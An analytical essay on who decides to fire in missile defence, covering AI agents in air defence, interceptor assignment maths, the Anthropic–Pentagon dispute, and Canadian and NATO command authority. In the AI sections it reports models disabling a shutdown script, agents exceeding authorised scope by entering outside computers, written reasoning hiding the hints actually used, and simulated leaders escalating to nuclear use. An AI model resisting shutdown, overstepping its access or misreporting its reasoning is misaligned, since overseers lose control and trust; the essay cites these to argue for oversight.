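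Software can give the order to stop an agent faster than a person can. *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (Axios, 2026) describes an Army test of new command software in which monitoring tools detected unusual behaviour in an application and quarantined it while investigators looked into it. Such a quarantine would be useful against a compromised agent, but a false alarm during an attack could remove a tool that the crew depends on. The defence therefore needs a fallback, such as the older fixed rules, also because an officer who expects the screens to go blank will hesitate to press stop.

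The stop control should also run on equipment that the agent can't alter. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, reported that some OpenAI models sometimes disabled a shutdown script in laboratory trials so they could finish their tasks.

The inquiry into Iran Air 655 could correct the crew's memories of the aircraft's altitude because the Aegis system had recorded it. An inquiry into an agent would need the sensor data, the instructions and priorities in force, every command the agent sent, and what the officer saw and when. The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, published advice that the Pentagon should insist on software that logs why it chose one course of action over another. A logged reason is useful, but it may not be the real cause of the choice. Investigators could test it by rerunning the same agent many times on the saved data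 with one detail changed.

To investigate a mistake, an inquiry would need the version of the model that made it, so someone has to keep a working copy. Hegseth wants new models in military use within 30 days of their public release, so that version might have been out of service for months by the time the inquiry started.

### How agents differ from fixed rules

An Aegis crew can read the rule that made the ship fire, and that rule always gives the same result for the same data. Agents built on language models can be less consistent. In 2024, Aryan Shrivastava, Jessica Hullman and Max Lamparth repeatedly asked five language models the same open questions about a military crisis, and the answers often differed in substance. Rewording a question without changing its meaning could also change the answer, even with the models' randomness turned off.

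This means more testing is needed. If an agent completes *n* independent trials without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. To show a rate below one in 10,000, they need about 30,000 trials without a failure. If the Pentagon replaces the model every month and each new model has to be tested again, they need about 1,000 trials a day. A simulator could run that many, but the result would only hold for attacks like the simulated ones. Fixed-rule software needs realistic tests too, as the loss of the Tornado showed, but engineers can also inspect its rules.

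The agent's own explanation is a poor substitute for that inspection. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave language models exam questions with hints to the answers, then checked whether the models' written reasoning mentioned the hints they had used. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did so about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's about 39%. Newer models may disclose more. Still, an officer who reads a convincing reason on her screen can't assume that it is what led to the agent's decision, and she has no time to investigate.

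Adding agents to check the first one helps less than it seems to, because their errors can overlap. Suppose three agents each misidentify 2% of friendly aircraft. All three will be wrong about the same aircraft once in 125,000 cases if their errors are independent, but about once in 100 if half of each agent's errors come from a shared weakness. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in 2025 and found, on one set of questions, that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The best models tended to make similar mistakes even when different companies had built them. A supervisor could therefore treat agreement among three agents as strong evidence when it may be little better than one agent's judgment.

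Her information will also have gone through more stages of processing. One agent might judge the tracks and another might condense the results into "four hostile, one doubtful". If the first agent noted that the query system was down and the second left this out as a minor detail, the officer is in the same position as the Gettysburg's crew. Automation bias would make her less likely to ask for the missing detail. She needs access to the original radar data and practice in checking it when the summary looks fine.

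Agents have advantages over fixed rules. The Patriot that shot down the Tornado could not look for an explanation of the missing radio reply. An agent could compare the aircraft's path with the landing schedule, notice that several friendly aircraft had stopped replying at once, and suggest a fault. Using agents to gather and question evidence is therefore easier to justify than letting them fire, because a mistaken query takes a few seconds of radar time, while a mistaken launch can kill a crew.

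### Two interceptors and two cities

Once the defenders have a list of threats and a limited stock of interceptors, they have to decide which interceptor goes to which threat. Gopalaswamy and Dant see this as one of the hardest parts of Golden Dome, because several orbiting interceptors could reach the same missile and each can be used only once. Mathematicians call it the weapon-target assignment problem. In its standard form, the software looks for the assignment that makes this sum as small as possible:

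*Expected loss = Σᵢ vᵢ × Πⱼ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ*

Here *i* stands for a threat and *j* for an interceptor. The weight *vᵢ* is the value of threat *i*'s target, and *pᵢⱼ* is the chance that interceptor *j* destroys threat *i*. The number *xᵢⱼ* is 1 if the defenders send interceptor *j* at threat *i*, and 0 if they don't. Each interceptor can go to at most one threat, so for every *j* the *xᵢⱼ* add up to no more than 1. The product is the chance that the threat survives every interceptor sent at it. An empty product counts as 1 because an unopposed threat gets through. The sum adds up these chances, each multiplied by *vᵢ*.

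Suppose one missile is heading for each of two cities, and the defenders have two interceptors, each with a 0.7 chance of stopping either missile. City A has a weight of 10. The defenders can send one interceptor at each missile or both at the missile heading for City A.

| Weight of City B | Expected loss with one interceptor each | Expected loss with both for City A | What the software chooses |
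|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.3 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 4.2 | 0.09 × 10 + 4 = 4.9 | One each |
| 2 | 0.3 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 3.6 | 0.09 × 10 + 2 = 2.9 | Both for City A |

City B has a 70% chance of being saved if its weight is 4, but with a weight of 2 it gets no interceptor and will be hit unless the missile malfunctions. Whoever chose the weight decided whether to defend City B, perhaps months earlier, without knowing that these two missiles would come. An officer who approves the software's plan during the attack may see only "optimal assignment" and not know that a slightly higher weight would have defended City B.

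The allocation changes when City B's weight passes 3. A second interceptor for City A is useful only if the first one misses, which happens 30% of the time, so City B gets an interceptor when its weight is more than 30% of City A's. This threshold depends on the estimate of the interceptor's reliability. If an engineer lowers that estimate from 0.7 to 0.5, the threshold rises to 5, and City B, with its weight of 4, loses its interceptor even though nobody has changed the weights.

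People also choose the formula. It adds up losses, so it can leave a small city undefended if that slightly improves the protection of a large one. The planners could add a rule that every threatened city gets at least one interceptor. With the weight at 2, the rule would raise the expected loss from 2.9 to 3.6. The formula also assumes that the defenders have seen the whole attack, although a careful commander would hold some interceptors back for a second wave.

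Defending against a large attack requires fast, specialised software. With 40 missiles and 60 different interceptors, there are about 10⁹⁷ possible assignments, so a program can't check them all and generally looks for a good answer instead of the best one. A language model reasoning in words is poorly suited to this task. Vishal Sikka, a former chief executive of the software company Infosys, argues that some tasks require more computation than such models can perform when producing an answer, Defense One reports. An agent can get round much of this limit by calling a separate program to do the calculation, but it could still give that program the wrong inputs. If it misjudges which city a missile is aimed at, for example, the program will assign interceptors based on the wrong target.

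### What simulations and tests show about agents

Most experiments with language models in military decisions concern crises between states. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested five models, each of which ran all eight countries in a fictional world for 14 turns. The models chose from 27 actions, from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models broadly agreed with the experts but could be more aggressive, depending on the model and its instructions.

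The concern remains with newer models. In 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London set three of them against each other in 21 simulated nuclear crises, and at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95% of the games. One model was restrained in games with no set end but much more aggressive in games with a deadline.

The escalation rates are of almost no use for predicting how agents would behave in missile defence. The models played heads of government in fictional scenarios where nobody could die and nuclear attack was an option. An agent that chooses between two launchers cannot order a nuclear attack, and shooting down a warhead is rarely an escalation. The models' sensitivity to instructions and deadlines is more relevant, since an air defence agent would work under severe time pressure. Testers should check whether the agent's threshold for classifying an object as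 hostile changes as time runs out.

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that agents with real tools had exceeded their authorised scope during tests, in some cases by getting into outside organisations' computers. Those agents were working on hacking tasks, where finding a way round a barrier is part of the skill, and they had far more freedom than an air defence agent should have. The incidents are therefore weak evidence that an air defence agent would fire without permission. They are much stronger evidence that written instructions do not reliably confine a capable agent, and that developers can overestimate how well they have isolated their own agents. This supports keeping launch credentials where a missile defence agent cannot access them.

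### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The reliability of AI in weapons became a subject of public dispute early in 2026. In his January strategy for the Department of War, Hegseth told officials to use models free of usage restrictions that might limit lawful military applications. He also gave them 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services. Anthropic, whose Claude models the military was already using, would not accept this language without exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

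Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out the company's position on 26 February. He supported partially autonomous weapons and thought that fully autonomous ones might be critical to national defence. But he wrote that current AI systems were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", and said the Pentagon had not taken up an offer of joint research to improve the systems. The Pentagon replied that it did not want weapons that operated without human involvement, but objected to a private company deciding which lawful operations the armed forces could carry out.

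The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally meant for suppliers that a foreign adversary might exploit. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures in March. In April, an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation.

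During the negotiations, the Pentagon asked Amodei whether it could use Claude to help shoot down an ICBM headed for the United States, according to a defence official cited by The Washington Post. The official said Amodei answered that the Pentagon could call the company and they would work it out. Anthropic called this account false and said it had agreed to let the military use Claude for missile defence. No recording or transcript is public, so the reported question is better established than Amodei's answer.

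Nobody could sensibly run a missile defence that needed a supplier's permission during an attack, but the parties can settle permission in the contract beforehand, as governments settle rules of engagement before a war. The hypothetical is therefore a weak argument against having any limits. It also doesn't address the harder question of how much Claude would be allowed to do. Amodei defined fully autonomous weapons as those that take people out of the loop entirely. His exception would probably not apply to a system with a supervisor who could stop it, but it would apply to the "fully automated" end of Guetlein's dial, unless Anthropic's agreement on missile defence covered that too.

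OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon as the talks with Anthropic collapsed. OpenAI's published terms bar its models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law or policy requires human control. Directive 3000.09 allows supervised air defences to fire without a human approving each shot, so this clause would probably restrict little in missile defence.

Anthropic has the stronger argument about reliability, because language models' answers can vary widely and their reasons are hard to check. The Pentagon has a fair point about accountability, because voters can remove a government that misuses a weapon but not a company that withholds one. Neither position gives an ally a say in the choice. If the Pentagon later uses such a model in a shared defence system, the limits on it will come from a contract between an American company and the American government, and the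 ally may never see that contract.

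## What Canada decides in NORAD

Canada is better placed than most American allies because its officers serve in NORAD, the command that detects attacks on North America and directs part of the defence. Their authority depends on the weapon. A Canadian general in charge of NORAD could order fighters to shoot down a cruise missile, but could only help warn of a ballistic missile.

### NORAD's missions and staff

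NORAD has three missions. Aerospace warning means detecting an attack by aircraft, missiles or spacecraft, checking that it is real and telling both governments. Aerospace control means policing both countries' airspace and defending it against aircraft and cruise missiles. Maritime warning means reporting threats in the seas around the continent and leaving the response to national forces.

Aerospace control is NORAD's visible peacetime mission. Guillot told the US Senate in *Statement of General Gregory M. Guillot* (2026) that NORAD fighters took off at short notice 77 times in 2025 to deal with unauthorised aircraft around Washington and in other restricted areas, and patrols already in the air responded another 136 times. American and Canadian aircraft also intercepted long-range Russian aircraft near the continent 16 times.

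Guillot, an American general, commands NORAD, which answers to both countries, and US Northern Command, which answers only to Washington. His deputy at NORAD, Lieutenant-General Iain Huddleston, is Canadian. Under the 1958 agreement, published by the Government of Canada, the commander and deputy must come from different countries, both governments must approve them, and the deputy takes command when the commander is away. The commander is traditionally American.

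Under the 2006 agreement now in force, the commander is responsible to each government through its most senior military officer. The Government of Canada says the commander and the deputy also remain subject to their own countries' laws and policies. If the commander, Guillot, were out of contact, his deputy, Huddleston, would take over NORAD but would still be bound by Canadian law. Huddleston would not take over Northern Command, which has a separate American deputy.

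NORAD divides the continent into an Alaskan region, a Canadian region and one for the rest of the United States. Each region has a commander from its own country and some staff officers from the other. The 1958 NORAD agreement let these commanders send reinforcements across the border on their own authority, so an American fighter could fly over Canada under a Canadian general's direction. Each country kept control of its own forces' discipline and training.

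### A cruise missile from the north

If a Russian bomber launches a cruise missile at an air base in Alberta and a radar detects it, staff at the Canadian Air Defence Sector in North Bay, Ontario, identify the track and direct fighters to it, probably from Cold Lake, Alberta. American fighters from Alaska can join them. The order to fire comes through NORAD, under rules both governments have already accepted, and the officer who gives it may be Canadian. The public record does not show how far down the chain of command that authority extends. If the missile is heading for Montana instead, NORAD is still responsible for the defence.

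Canada therefore has a real role in this decision, but it may not get the chance to play it. James Fergusson, who co-wrote *Action-Reaction*, told the House of Commons Standing Committee on National Defence in October 2025 that Canada had been "in the dark" about long-range cruise missiles in the Arctic for a decade (*Evidence*, 2025). The existing chain of northern radars was designed to spot bombers, but Morrison and colleagues explain that bombers deep inside Russian territory can now launch stealthy missiles that reach the Canadian Arctic. General Glen VanHerck, who commanded NORAD until 2024, compared the radars to a picket fence that such missiles can get through.

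Canada plans to have over-the-horizon radars working from 2029, which should give earlier warning. But it has no ground-based defence against missiles, so for now it depends on having a fighter close enough to intercept them.

### A ballistic missile from North Korea

If North Korea fires a ballistic missile at North America, NORAD again gives the warning. According to VanHerck in Breaking Defense's *Canada is still interested in Golden Dome. What can it bring*, NORAD then has minutes to judge whether the missile threatens the continent and whether it is heading for the president or the prime minister. Canadians take part in that assessment. If the missile is a threat and the defence is going to engage it, VanHerck said, "I would have to change hats and put on my NORTHCOM hat".

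The general who commands NORAD also heads US Northern Command, and he acts for the United States alone when he decides whether to intercept a missile. The crews who would launch the interceptors belong to the US Army National Guard and work for Northern Command. A Canadian officer who reports that a missile is heading for Vancouver has no recognised power to order an interception or to stop one.

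| Threat | Who warns | Who directs the defence | Canada's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft or cruise missile | NORAD | NORAD | Shares the command and supplies some of the fighters |
| Hostile ship or submarine | NORAD | National forces (Northern Command for the United States) | Helps to warn, and can act with its own navy |
| Ballistic missile | NORAD | Northern Command | Helps to warn and assess |

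The United States might still choose to defend Vancouver, but it has not promised to. Lieutenant-General Pierre St-Amand, then NORAD's Canadian deputy commander, told members of parliament in September 2017 that American policy was not to defend Canada against a ballistic missile, and that the Americans alone would decide whether to do so in the moment. Policy may have changed since. Some Canadian cities are partly protected by being close to American ones. Vancouver is less than 200 km from Seattle, and Windsor is across a river from Detroit. Early in a missile's flight, the defenders may not know which side of the border it will hit, so they would have reason to fire to protect American cities. Edmonton has less of this protection because it is much further from any large American city.

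One attacker could force several changes of command. In an example VanHerck gave, Northern Command would deal with a hostile vessel off the coast, but if the vessel launched a cruise missile, NORAD would defend against the missile. If the next missile were ballistic, the general would have to switch back to Northern Command. Christopher Coates, a former deputy commander of NORAD, told the parliamentary committee that differences between Canadian and American policy create a seam that an attacker could exploit. Switching between commands probably takes little time while one person leads both. It would take longer if the United States gave the jobs to two people, which could happen. Breaking Defense reports that the Pentagon has considered merging Northern Command with the command for Latin America, and that it is unclear whether the same officer would then still lead NORAD.

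Hypersonic glide vehicles make the division even less clear, because they launch on a ballistic missile and then glide and manoeuvre towards the target. Fergusson expects Canada to leave defence against them to the United States unless the two governments widen NORAD's mission.

### How the split arose

Canada's reluctance to take part in missile defence is older than the present interceptors. When Canada and the United States renewed the NORAD agreement in 1968, they added a clause saying that it did not commit Canada to active defence against ballistic missiles. They dropped the clause in 1981, but little changed because the United States had no such defence in operation then.

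The question came up again after President George W. Bush withdrew from the treaty that limited missile defences. In December 2002 he announced that the United States would have a working system by the end of 2004, and the first interceptors were in Alaska by the summer of that year, according to evidence given to the House of Commons of Canada. To use them, American commanders needed warning of each attack, which NORAD, a binational command, provided.

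Canada and the United States amended the NORAD agreement on 5 August 2004. The Canadian Department of National Defence's *Canada and United States Amend NORAD Agreement* (2004) explains that NORAD could now pass the missile warnings it had provided for 30 years to the American commands responsible for missile defence. Without the amendment, the United States might have had to set up a parallel arrangement, according to Aviation Week's *Canada Gives Nod for NORAD to Alert U.S. Missile Defenses*.

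The amendment kept Canadians involved in missile warning, but Canada got no say over the interceptors in return. Canada might have bargained harder, but most of the satellites and radars were American, so the United States could eventually have managed without NORAD, and Canada would have lost a mission it valued.

On 24 February 2005, Paul Martin's government announced that Canada would not take part in the American missile defence system. Missile defence was unpopular with Canadian voters, and Martin led a minority government. Two days earlier, his choice for ambassador to Washington, Frank McKenna, had said that Canada was already in effect part of the system because of the 2004 amendment. The American ambassador, Paul Cellucci, said he could not understand why Canada would give up its say in how to respond to a missile that might be heading towards it. Martin replied that he still expected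 the United States to consult Canada before intercepting anything in Canadian airspace. No published agreement requires this consultation, and there would be very little time for it if North Korea launched a missile.

In the Network for Strategic Analysis' *Should Canada Join the Golden Dome?* (2025), a collection of four expert opinions, Andrea Charron attributes Canada's lack of a say over ballistic missiles to its 2005 refusal to join the American missile defence system. This seems only partly right. The refusal explains why Canada is outside the system, but there is no public evidence that the United States had offered to share the decision to launch interceptors. Jean-François Bélanger, another contributor, writes that the Bush administration had demanded an "asymmetrical participation" that put Canada off. If he is right, joining in 2005 might have given Canada better information and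 a place in the planning but still left the launch decision to an American.

The policy changed again on 15 July 2025, when Canada's defence minister lifted all restrictions on air and missile defence. Fergusson told the parliamentary committee that this puzzled him because he had not known of any restrictions on air defence. He assumed that Canada was signalling an interest in Golden Dome. But the minister had not used the word "ballistic", so the scope of the change was unclear. Fergusson thought it very unlikely that formal negotiations had begun. Lifting a restriction allows Canadian officials to ask for a part in ballistic missile defence, but the United States has to agree.

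### The Cuban missile crisis

NORAD's formal rules are a poor guide to Canada's influence in a crisis because, as in October 1962, governments can delay and officers can act before their governments decide.

On the evening of 22 October, President John F. Kennedy announced that the Soviet Union was placing nuclear missiles in Cuba. American forces went on higher alert, and NORAD asked Canada to do the same with its air defence squadrons, which required the Canadian government's approval. The prime minister, John Diefenbaker, had learned of the crisis from an American envoy only about two hours before Kennedy's speech. He felt that Kennedy should have consulted him instead of just informing him, and he held back his approval until 24 October.

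Canadian squadrons did not wait for Diefenbaker, because the defence minister, Douglas Harkness, had quietly told the military to take most of the necessary steps without announcing an alert. Diefenbaker's delay therefore affected continental defence much less than it appeared to, though it had a much larger effect on relations with Washington. The delay did not stop the Americans from raising their own alert.

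The episode shows that Canada could, at least formally, withhold its own forces. That gives it influence over a defence that needs Canadian fighters and airfields, but far less over interceptors in Alaska, which American crews can launch without Canadian equipment.

### 11 September 2001

When hijackers attacked New York and Washington in 2001, a Canadian, Major-General Rick Findley, was running NORAD's operations centre in Colorado. His superior, an American, was at another headquarters when the attacks began. Findley led the staff who were trying to find out which aircraft were missing and to launch fighters, most of which were American and flew over American cities.

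This is good evidence that Americans would accept a Canadian's direction in an emergency. It does not prove, as people sometimes claim, that a Canadian can command the defence of the United States, because the gravest decision of the day, whether to shoot down hijacked airliners, was not his to make. According to the 9/11 Commission, which investigated the attacks for the US government, Vice President Dick Cheney passed on the authority to do so, saying that the president had approved it. NORAD's north-eastern headquarters learned of this at 10:31, almost half an hour after the last hijacked airliner had crashed. Officers there did not pass the order to the pilots because they were unsure how it should be carried out.

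Canada faced a smaller version of the same decision that day. A Korean Air jumbo jet on its way to Alaska mistakenly sent the code for a hijacking, and American fighters escorted it to Whitehorse in Yukon. Jean Chrétien, the prime minister, later said he had agreed in principle that the fighters could shoot it down, but wanted to be called again before they did. He was treating the decision over Canadian territory as his own, even though the fighters were American. The airliner landed safely.

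According to the Canadian Naval Review, Canada and the United States later each adopted "a different protocol for the interception of hijacked aircraft", and the United States delegated authority to a military commander. Canada seems to have kept that authority closer to its ministers. A hijacked airliner that crosses the border could therefore come under different rules while the same NORAD staff are following it.

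### The object over Yukon

On 11 February 2023, an American F-22 fighter shot down an unidentified object over central Yukon, a week after another F-22 had destroyed a Chinese surveillance balloon off South Carolina. NORAD had detected the object over Alaska the evening before, and it had drifted into Canada at about 12,000 metres, an altitude at which it could have endangered airliners.

Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced that he had ordered the shootdown. President Joe Biden, after speaking to Trudeau, had authorised American fighters assigned to NORAD to carry it out with Canada. Canadian CF-18s had also taken off. General Wayne Eyre, Canada's top military officer, said that whichever aircraft got the best first shot was to take it, and that was the American F-22.

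Canada's prime minister and the US president both approved the use of force over Canada, and an American pilot fired. This is about as much control as a smaller ally can expect when it does not fire the weapon itself. The process worked partly because the object moved only as fast as the wind. If the two leaders needed ten minutes to arrange and finish a telephone call, a cruise missile flying at 300 metres per second would travel 180 km in that time, so both governments would have to approve the use of force in advance.

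The object was probably harmless. Biden said a few days later that it and two others shot down that weekend were most likely balloons belonging to companies, hobbyists or researchers. Search teams never found the wreckage in Yukon. The two heads of government likely made a mistake despite several hours of observation, because nobody had the information needed to identify the object.

Canada had influence in these episodes because it owned some of the forces or because the target was over its territory. Neither would give it much influence over an American interceptor that destroys a ballistic missile in space. Even if the warhead passed high above Canada, Canada could at most object afterwards.

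### The talks on Golden Dome

President Trump said in May 2025 that Canada wanted to join Golden Dome and would pay its fair share. He soon named a price of $61 billion, or nothing if Canada became part of the United States, according to Trend's Slovak report *Trump ponúka Kanade obranu zadarmo, ak sa vzdá suverenity*. Paul Meyer, a former Canadian diplomat writing for the Network for Strategic Analysis, puts the price at roughly $100 billion, but he may have been rounding up a figure in Canadian dollars.

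Even the lower price is about a third of Guetlein's estimate for the whole programme and more than twice the C$38 billion (about US$28 billion) that Canada has promised for modernising NORAD. Trump has not said publicly what Canada would get for it. The money might pay for interceptors that defend Canadian cities, for access to data or only for permission to take part, and these are worth very different amounts.

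Within days, Prime Minister Mark Carney confirmed early talks, according to Hindustan Times' *Canada supports Golden Dome, considers joining US in defence project*. He later told a Montreal audience that Canada would willingly take part if the project served its interests, and that he could imagine many scenarios in which it would. A defence spokesperson told Breaking Defense that Canada would join only if joining was right for both parties. These conditions are broad enough to let Carney accept or refuse almost any offer. Neither he nor the spokesperson asked for a part in launch decisions in these statements, although Carney may be asking for one in private.

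Canadian officers prefer the term "Continental Shield". In TWZ's *Canadian NORAD Commander Explains Urgent Need For Better Sensing*, Major-General Chris McKenna, who commands NORAD's Canadian region, called Golden Dome the American brand for it. He wants Canada to improve its sensors and command systems and to look at ground-based interceptors, but he leaves the question of orbital interceptors to politicians. He says the governments are negotiating specific investments. If they are discussing nothing else, they may agree on what Canada will buy before anyone has settled which decisions it will make.

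### The command changes of 2026

When Fergusson spoke to parliament in October 2025, he believed that Golden Dome belonged to US Space Command, where Canada would have found it harder to get information. But on 15 January 2026 U.S. Northern Command (2026) announced a new Joint Task Force-Gold to bring together the missile defence of the American homeland. Rafferty has since replaced its first commander, Lieutenant General Sean Gainey. Its roughly 100 people came from a missile defence headquarters under Space Command, according to ExecutiveGov. On 30 January the Space Force also set up a component under Northern Command with duties that include missile warning and tracking, according to Task & Purpose's *Space Force stands up new command for the Northern Hemisphere* (2026).

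These moves put the American side of Golden Dome under Guillot, the general who commands both NORAD and Northern Command. That probably helps Canada in practice, because the two commands share a headquarters where Canadians already work, but it doesn't give Canada any new authority. Guillot told the Senate that the task force reports directly to Northern Command, and he did not mention a Canadian role in it.

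He also listed aircraft and advanced cruise missiles among the threats that Golden Dome should counter. NORAD is responsible for defending against those, and Canada has more say in that work than in any other part of the defence. If American planners connect new cruise missile interceptors to a national network under Northern Command, Canada could lose influence even if the NORAD agreement stays the same. A Canadian might still command the fighters, but an American officer with better sensors could already have fired another weapon. Morrison and colleagues warn more generally that the United States could take back national control of its homeland defence if Canada proves an unreliable partner.

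The roles the task force gives its three operations centres will be an early sign of whether Canadians will share in its decisions. Two of the centres are in Colorado, at Schriever and at Peterson, the headquarters of both NORAD and Northern Command. The third is at Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida, which already houses the NORAD region that defends most of the United States against aircraft. Canadians serve at Tyndall, and they could stay in the chain of command if it handles cruise missiles under NORAD's authority, but under Northern Command they may be able only to observe.

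In mid-October Colonel Kevin Stonerook, the task force's deputy commander, said that another planning session would be held at the end of the month and that "there's a lot we still have to figure out," according to Military Times' *US Army support for Golden Dome missile shield takes shape* (2026). No result seems to have become public by early December. Canadian officers can influence such plans. In July, Huddleston opened a seminar where 20 senior officials ranked the military capabilities that both countries need in the Arctic, according to NORAD and USNORTHCOM (2026). An officer has more influence there over where a radar goes, or what it can see, than anyone could have during an attack.

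### The reported limits on military cooperation

On 20 November 2026, The Washington Post reported that Hegseth had circulated a classified memorandum limiting military cooperation with Canada. The newspaper had not seen the memorandum, whose exact scope is unclear. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the guidance did not affect NORAD or cooperation on defence intelligence and through NATO.

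Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, said the memorandum mainly covered social events and appearances at research institutes, according to WFTV's *US senator says Pentagon restrictions on Canada focus on think tanks* (2026). He got this account from his delegation's Pentagon liaison. David McGuinty, Canada's defence minister, had not seen the document either, but said he had noticed no change. Arab News' *Canada defense chief sees no change despite reported US military curbs* reports that he told Reuters the two militaries still worked "hand in glove", including on integrated missile systems and on sending up fighters.

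The exemption for NORAD is plausible, because the United States would harm its own warning system by cutting Canadians out of it. The risk is greater for Golden Dome, which the Pentagon's list of exemptions did not mention. If American officers need permission to meet their Canadian counterparts outside NORAD, those counterparts may hear less about a system that others are still designing. Outlook India's *Trump Canada 51st State Threat* cites an unnamed official from one of the Five Eyes countries, an intelligence-sharing group that includes both states, who said the Americans had already shared less information over the past year. The claim comes from that one official and may have nothing to do with missile defence.

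### What the agreements allow

No published agreement gives Canada a part in the decision to launch an interceptor at a ballistic missile. The NORAD agreement does give Canada a share in the defence against aircraft and cruise missiles, through the Canadian officers who serve in the command and through the Canadian government, to which the commander answers along with the US government. There is no public agreement with Canada on Golden Dome. A secret understanding could exist, but public statements by former commanders such as VanHerck and St-Amand make one unlikely for the present system.

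Canada can propose changes to the arrangement. The 1996 renewal of the agreement created a procedure for consulting on aerospace defence cooperation, according to the Department of Defense. Since 2006 the agreement has had no expiry date, but the two governments must review it at least every four years, and either can request an earlier review, as NORAD announced at the time. Canada could therefore propose that NORAD take over ballistic missile defence. If the United States refused, the present arrangement would continue.

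### In the dark, or paying without control

Fergusson argues that Canada should seek that change. He wants NORAD to command the continent's defence against all missiles, including hypersonic and ballistic ones, with Canada making a real contribution in return. Otherwise, he told the committee, the United States will sideline NORAD or make it subordinate to an American command, and "Canada will be in the dark." Judging from past experience, he thinks Canada will get access to secret plans only after it formally negotiates to take part. It would therefore have to commit to some degree before it knows what it would be joining.

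Gaëlle Rivard Piché, who heads a Canadian defence institute, adds that Canada can't assume the United States would use scarce interceptors to defend Canadian targets in a large attack. This is a strong argument for having some defence but a weaker one for joining Golden Dome, because membership would not necessarily change whose cities are defended first. For more assurance, Canada would need a written commitment, its own interceptors or a say over the list of defended places.

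Staying out of Golden Dome would not keep Canada out of a war either. Charron points out that Canada's northern radars and its work in NORAD would make it part of the system whether or not it formally joined. An attacker who wanted to blind the system would have a reason to strike those radars. On this view, Canada might as well join and gain some influence, since it already carries some of the risk.

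Meyer rejects the whole project. He thinks that the interceptors are unlikely to work well enough and that Russia and China would respond by building more missiles. He also objects to putting weapons in space, which Canada has opposed for decades. A related argument, published by Queen's University, is that Canadian supporters of missile defence exaggerate the threat, because hypersonic weapons still have technical problems and Russia has used up many of its conventional weapons in Ukraine. That may be true of the next few years, but Russia can rebuild its stocks, and Canada would be buying a system meant to last for decades.

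The financial risk is easier to judge. For the 2027 budget year, the Pentagon requested only about $400 million for Golden Dome in its ordinary budget. It requested another $17.5 billion through a separate spending package that Congress may not pass. Canada could promise its share, and the Americans could then change the design or fail to fund their own share. Eric Sauve, a consultant to Canada's defence department, told Breaking Defense that officials also worry about simply being billed for a system built almost entirely by American industry.

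The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Fergusson's warning concerns information, and Canada could plausibly get more of that by joining. The critics are right that neither money nor membership would give a Canadian a part in the launch decision unless the agreement said so. Bélanger proposes that Canada join the work on sensors and data first, and pay for interceptors only once it has secured joint command over its territory, including a Canadian veto there, as well as access to the system's algorithm and a say in controlling costs. He also wants Canada to be able to withdraw if the United States adopts a policy on space weapons that Canada opposes. The order matters because Canada has less to bargain with once its radars are connected. In 2004 it agreed to let American missile defence use NORAD's warnings, and more than twenty years later it still has no say in what the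 Americans do with them.

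## Who decides in NATO missile defence

Unlike NORAD, which is a single command shared by two governments, NATO has 32 member governments, and individual members own most of the radars and interceptors in its missile defence. The members agree on plans and rules before an attack and allied commanders apply them, but the countries that own the weapons supply the crews who fire them.

### What the Council approves beforehand

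The North Atlantic Council, where every member has a seat, is NATO's highest political body. It works by consensus, so any one government can block a decision. The secretary-general often circulates a draft with a deadline, and the draft takes effect if no member objects by then.

According to NATO, a senior committee under the Council oversees missile defence and advises on policy, while the military staffs write the doctrine. The Council approves the operational plans and the rules of engagement. These plans and rules are secret, but to be usable they must settle which places to protect first, who may raise the alert level, how far down the chain of command engagement authority extends, and how much debris may fall on an ally's territory.

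The Council can't settle these matters during an attack. A ballistic missile with a range of 1,500 km flies for roughly ten minutes. If detection and tracking take two minutes and the interceptor needs three, five minutes remain, or about nine seconds for each government. The ambassadors would also have to ask their capitals for instructions. Even if every government had a 98% chance of agreeing in time, independently of the others, all 32 would do so only about half the time:

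*0.98³² ≈ 0.52*

Before an attack, each government has weeks to use the same veto. In January 2003, as the United States prepared to invade Iraq, it asked NATO to start planning the defence of Turkey, including Patriot batteries against Iraqi missiles. Belgium, France and Germany delayed this for about a month because they thought such planning would imply that war was inevitable. The other allies bypassed France by moving the decision to a defence committee on which France did not sit at the time, and Belgium and Germany gave way. Meanwhile, the Dutch government had independently offered Turkey its own Patriots, which the three objectors could not prevent.

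### The Supreme Allied Commander and Ramstein

NATO's air and missile defence is a network of national and alliance sensors, command posts and weapons. NATO puts it under the authority of the Supreme Allied Commander Europe, the general in charge of the alliance's military operations. Most NATO forces stay under national control until their governments transfer them for a particular operation, but this network also works in peacetime, when its fighter jets police allied airspace. The commander can therefore act at once within the plans and rules that the North Atlantic Council has approved, but has to ask the Council for wider rules.

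Allied Air Command at Ramstein, in Germany, runs the network for him. Regional centres below it, such as the one at Uedem near the Dutch border, send up fighters, and a team at Ramstein handles ballistic missiles. In April 2012 the headquarters ran simulated engagements with Patriot batteries in Germany and the Netherlands and an American destroyer in the Mediterranean, according to NATO (2012). The exercise tested whether one headquarters could link three countries' weapons, but it could not test whether their governments would release them in a crisis.

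The Supreme Allied Commander has always been an American, and he also heads US European Command, which answers only to Washington. NATO's air commander at Ramstein is by custom an American too, and also leads the US air forces in Europe. Similarly, one general in Colorado runs both NORAD and Northern Command. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance lists two missile defence centres at Ramstein, one American and one NATO. The air commander could in principle learn of a missile through either centre, and order fire as an allied commander or as an American one.

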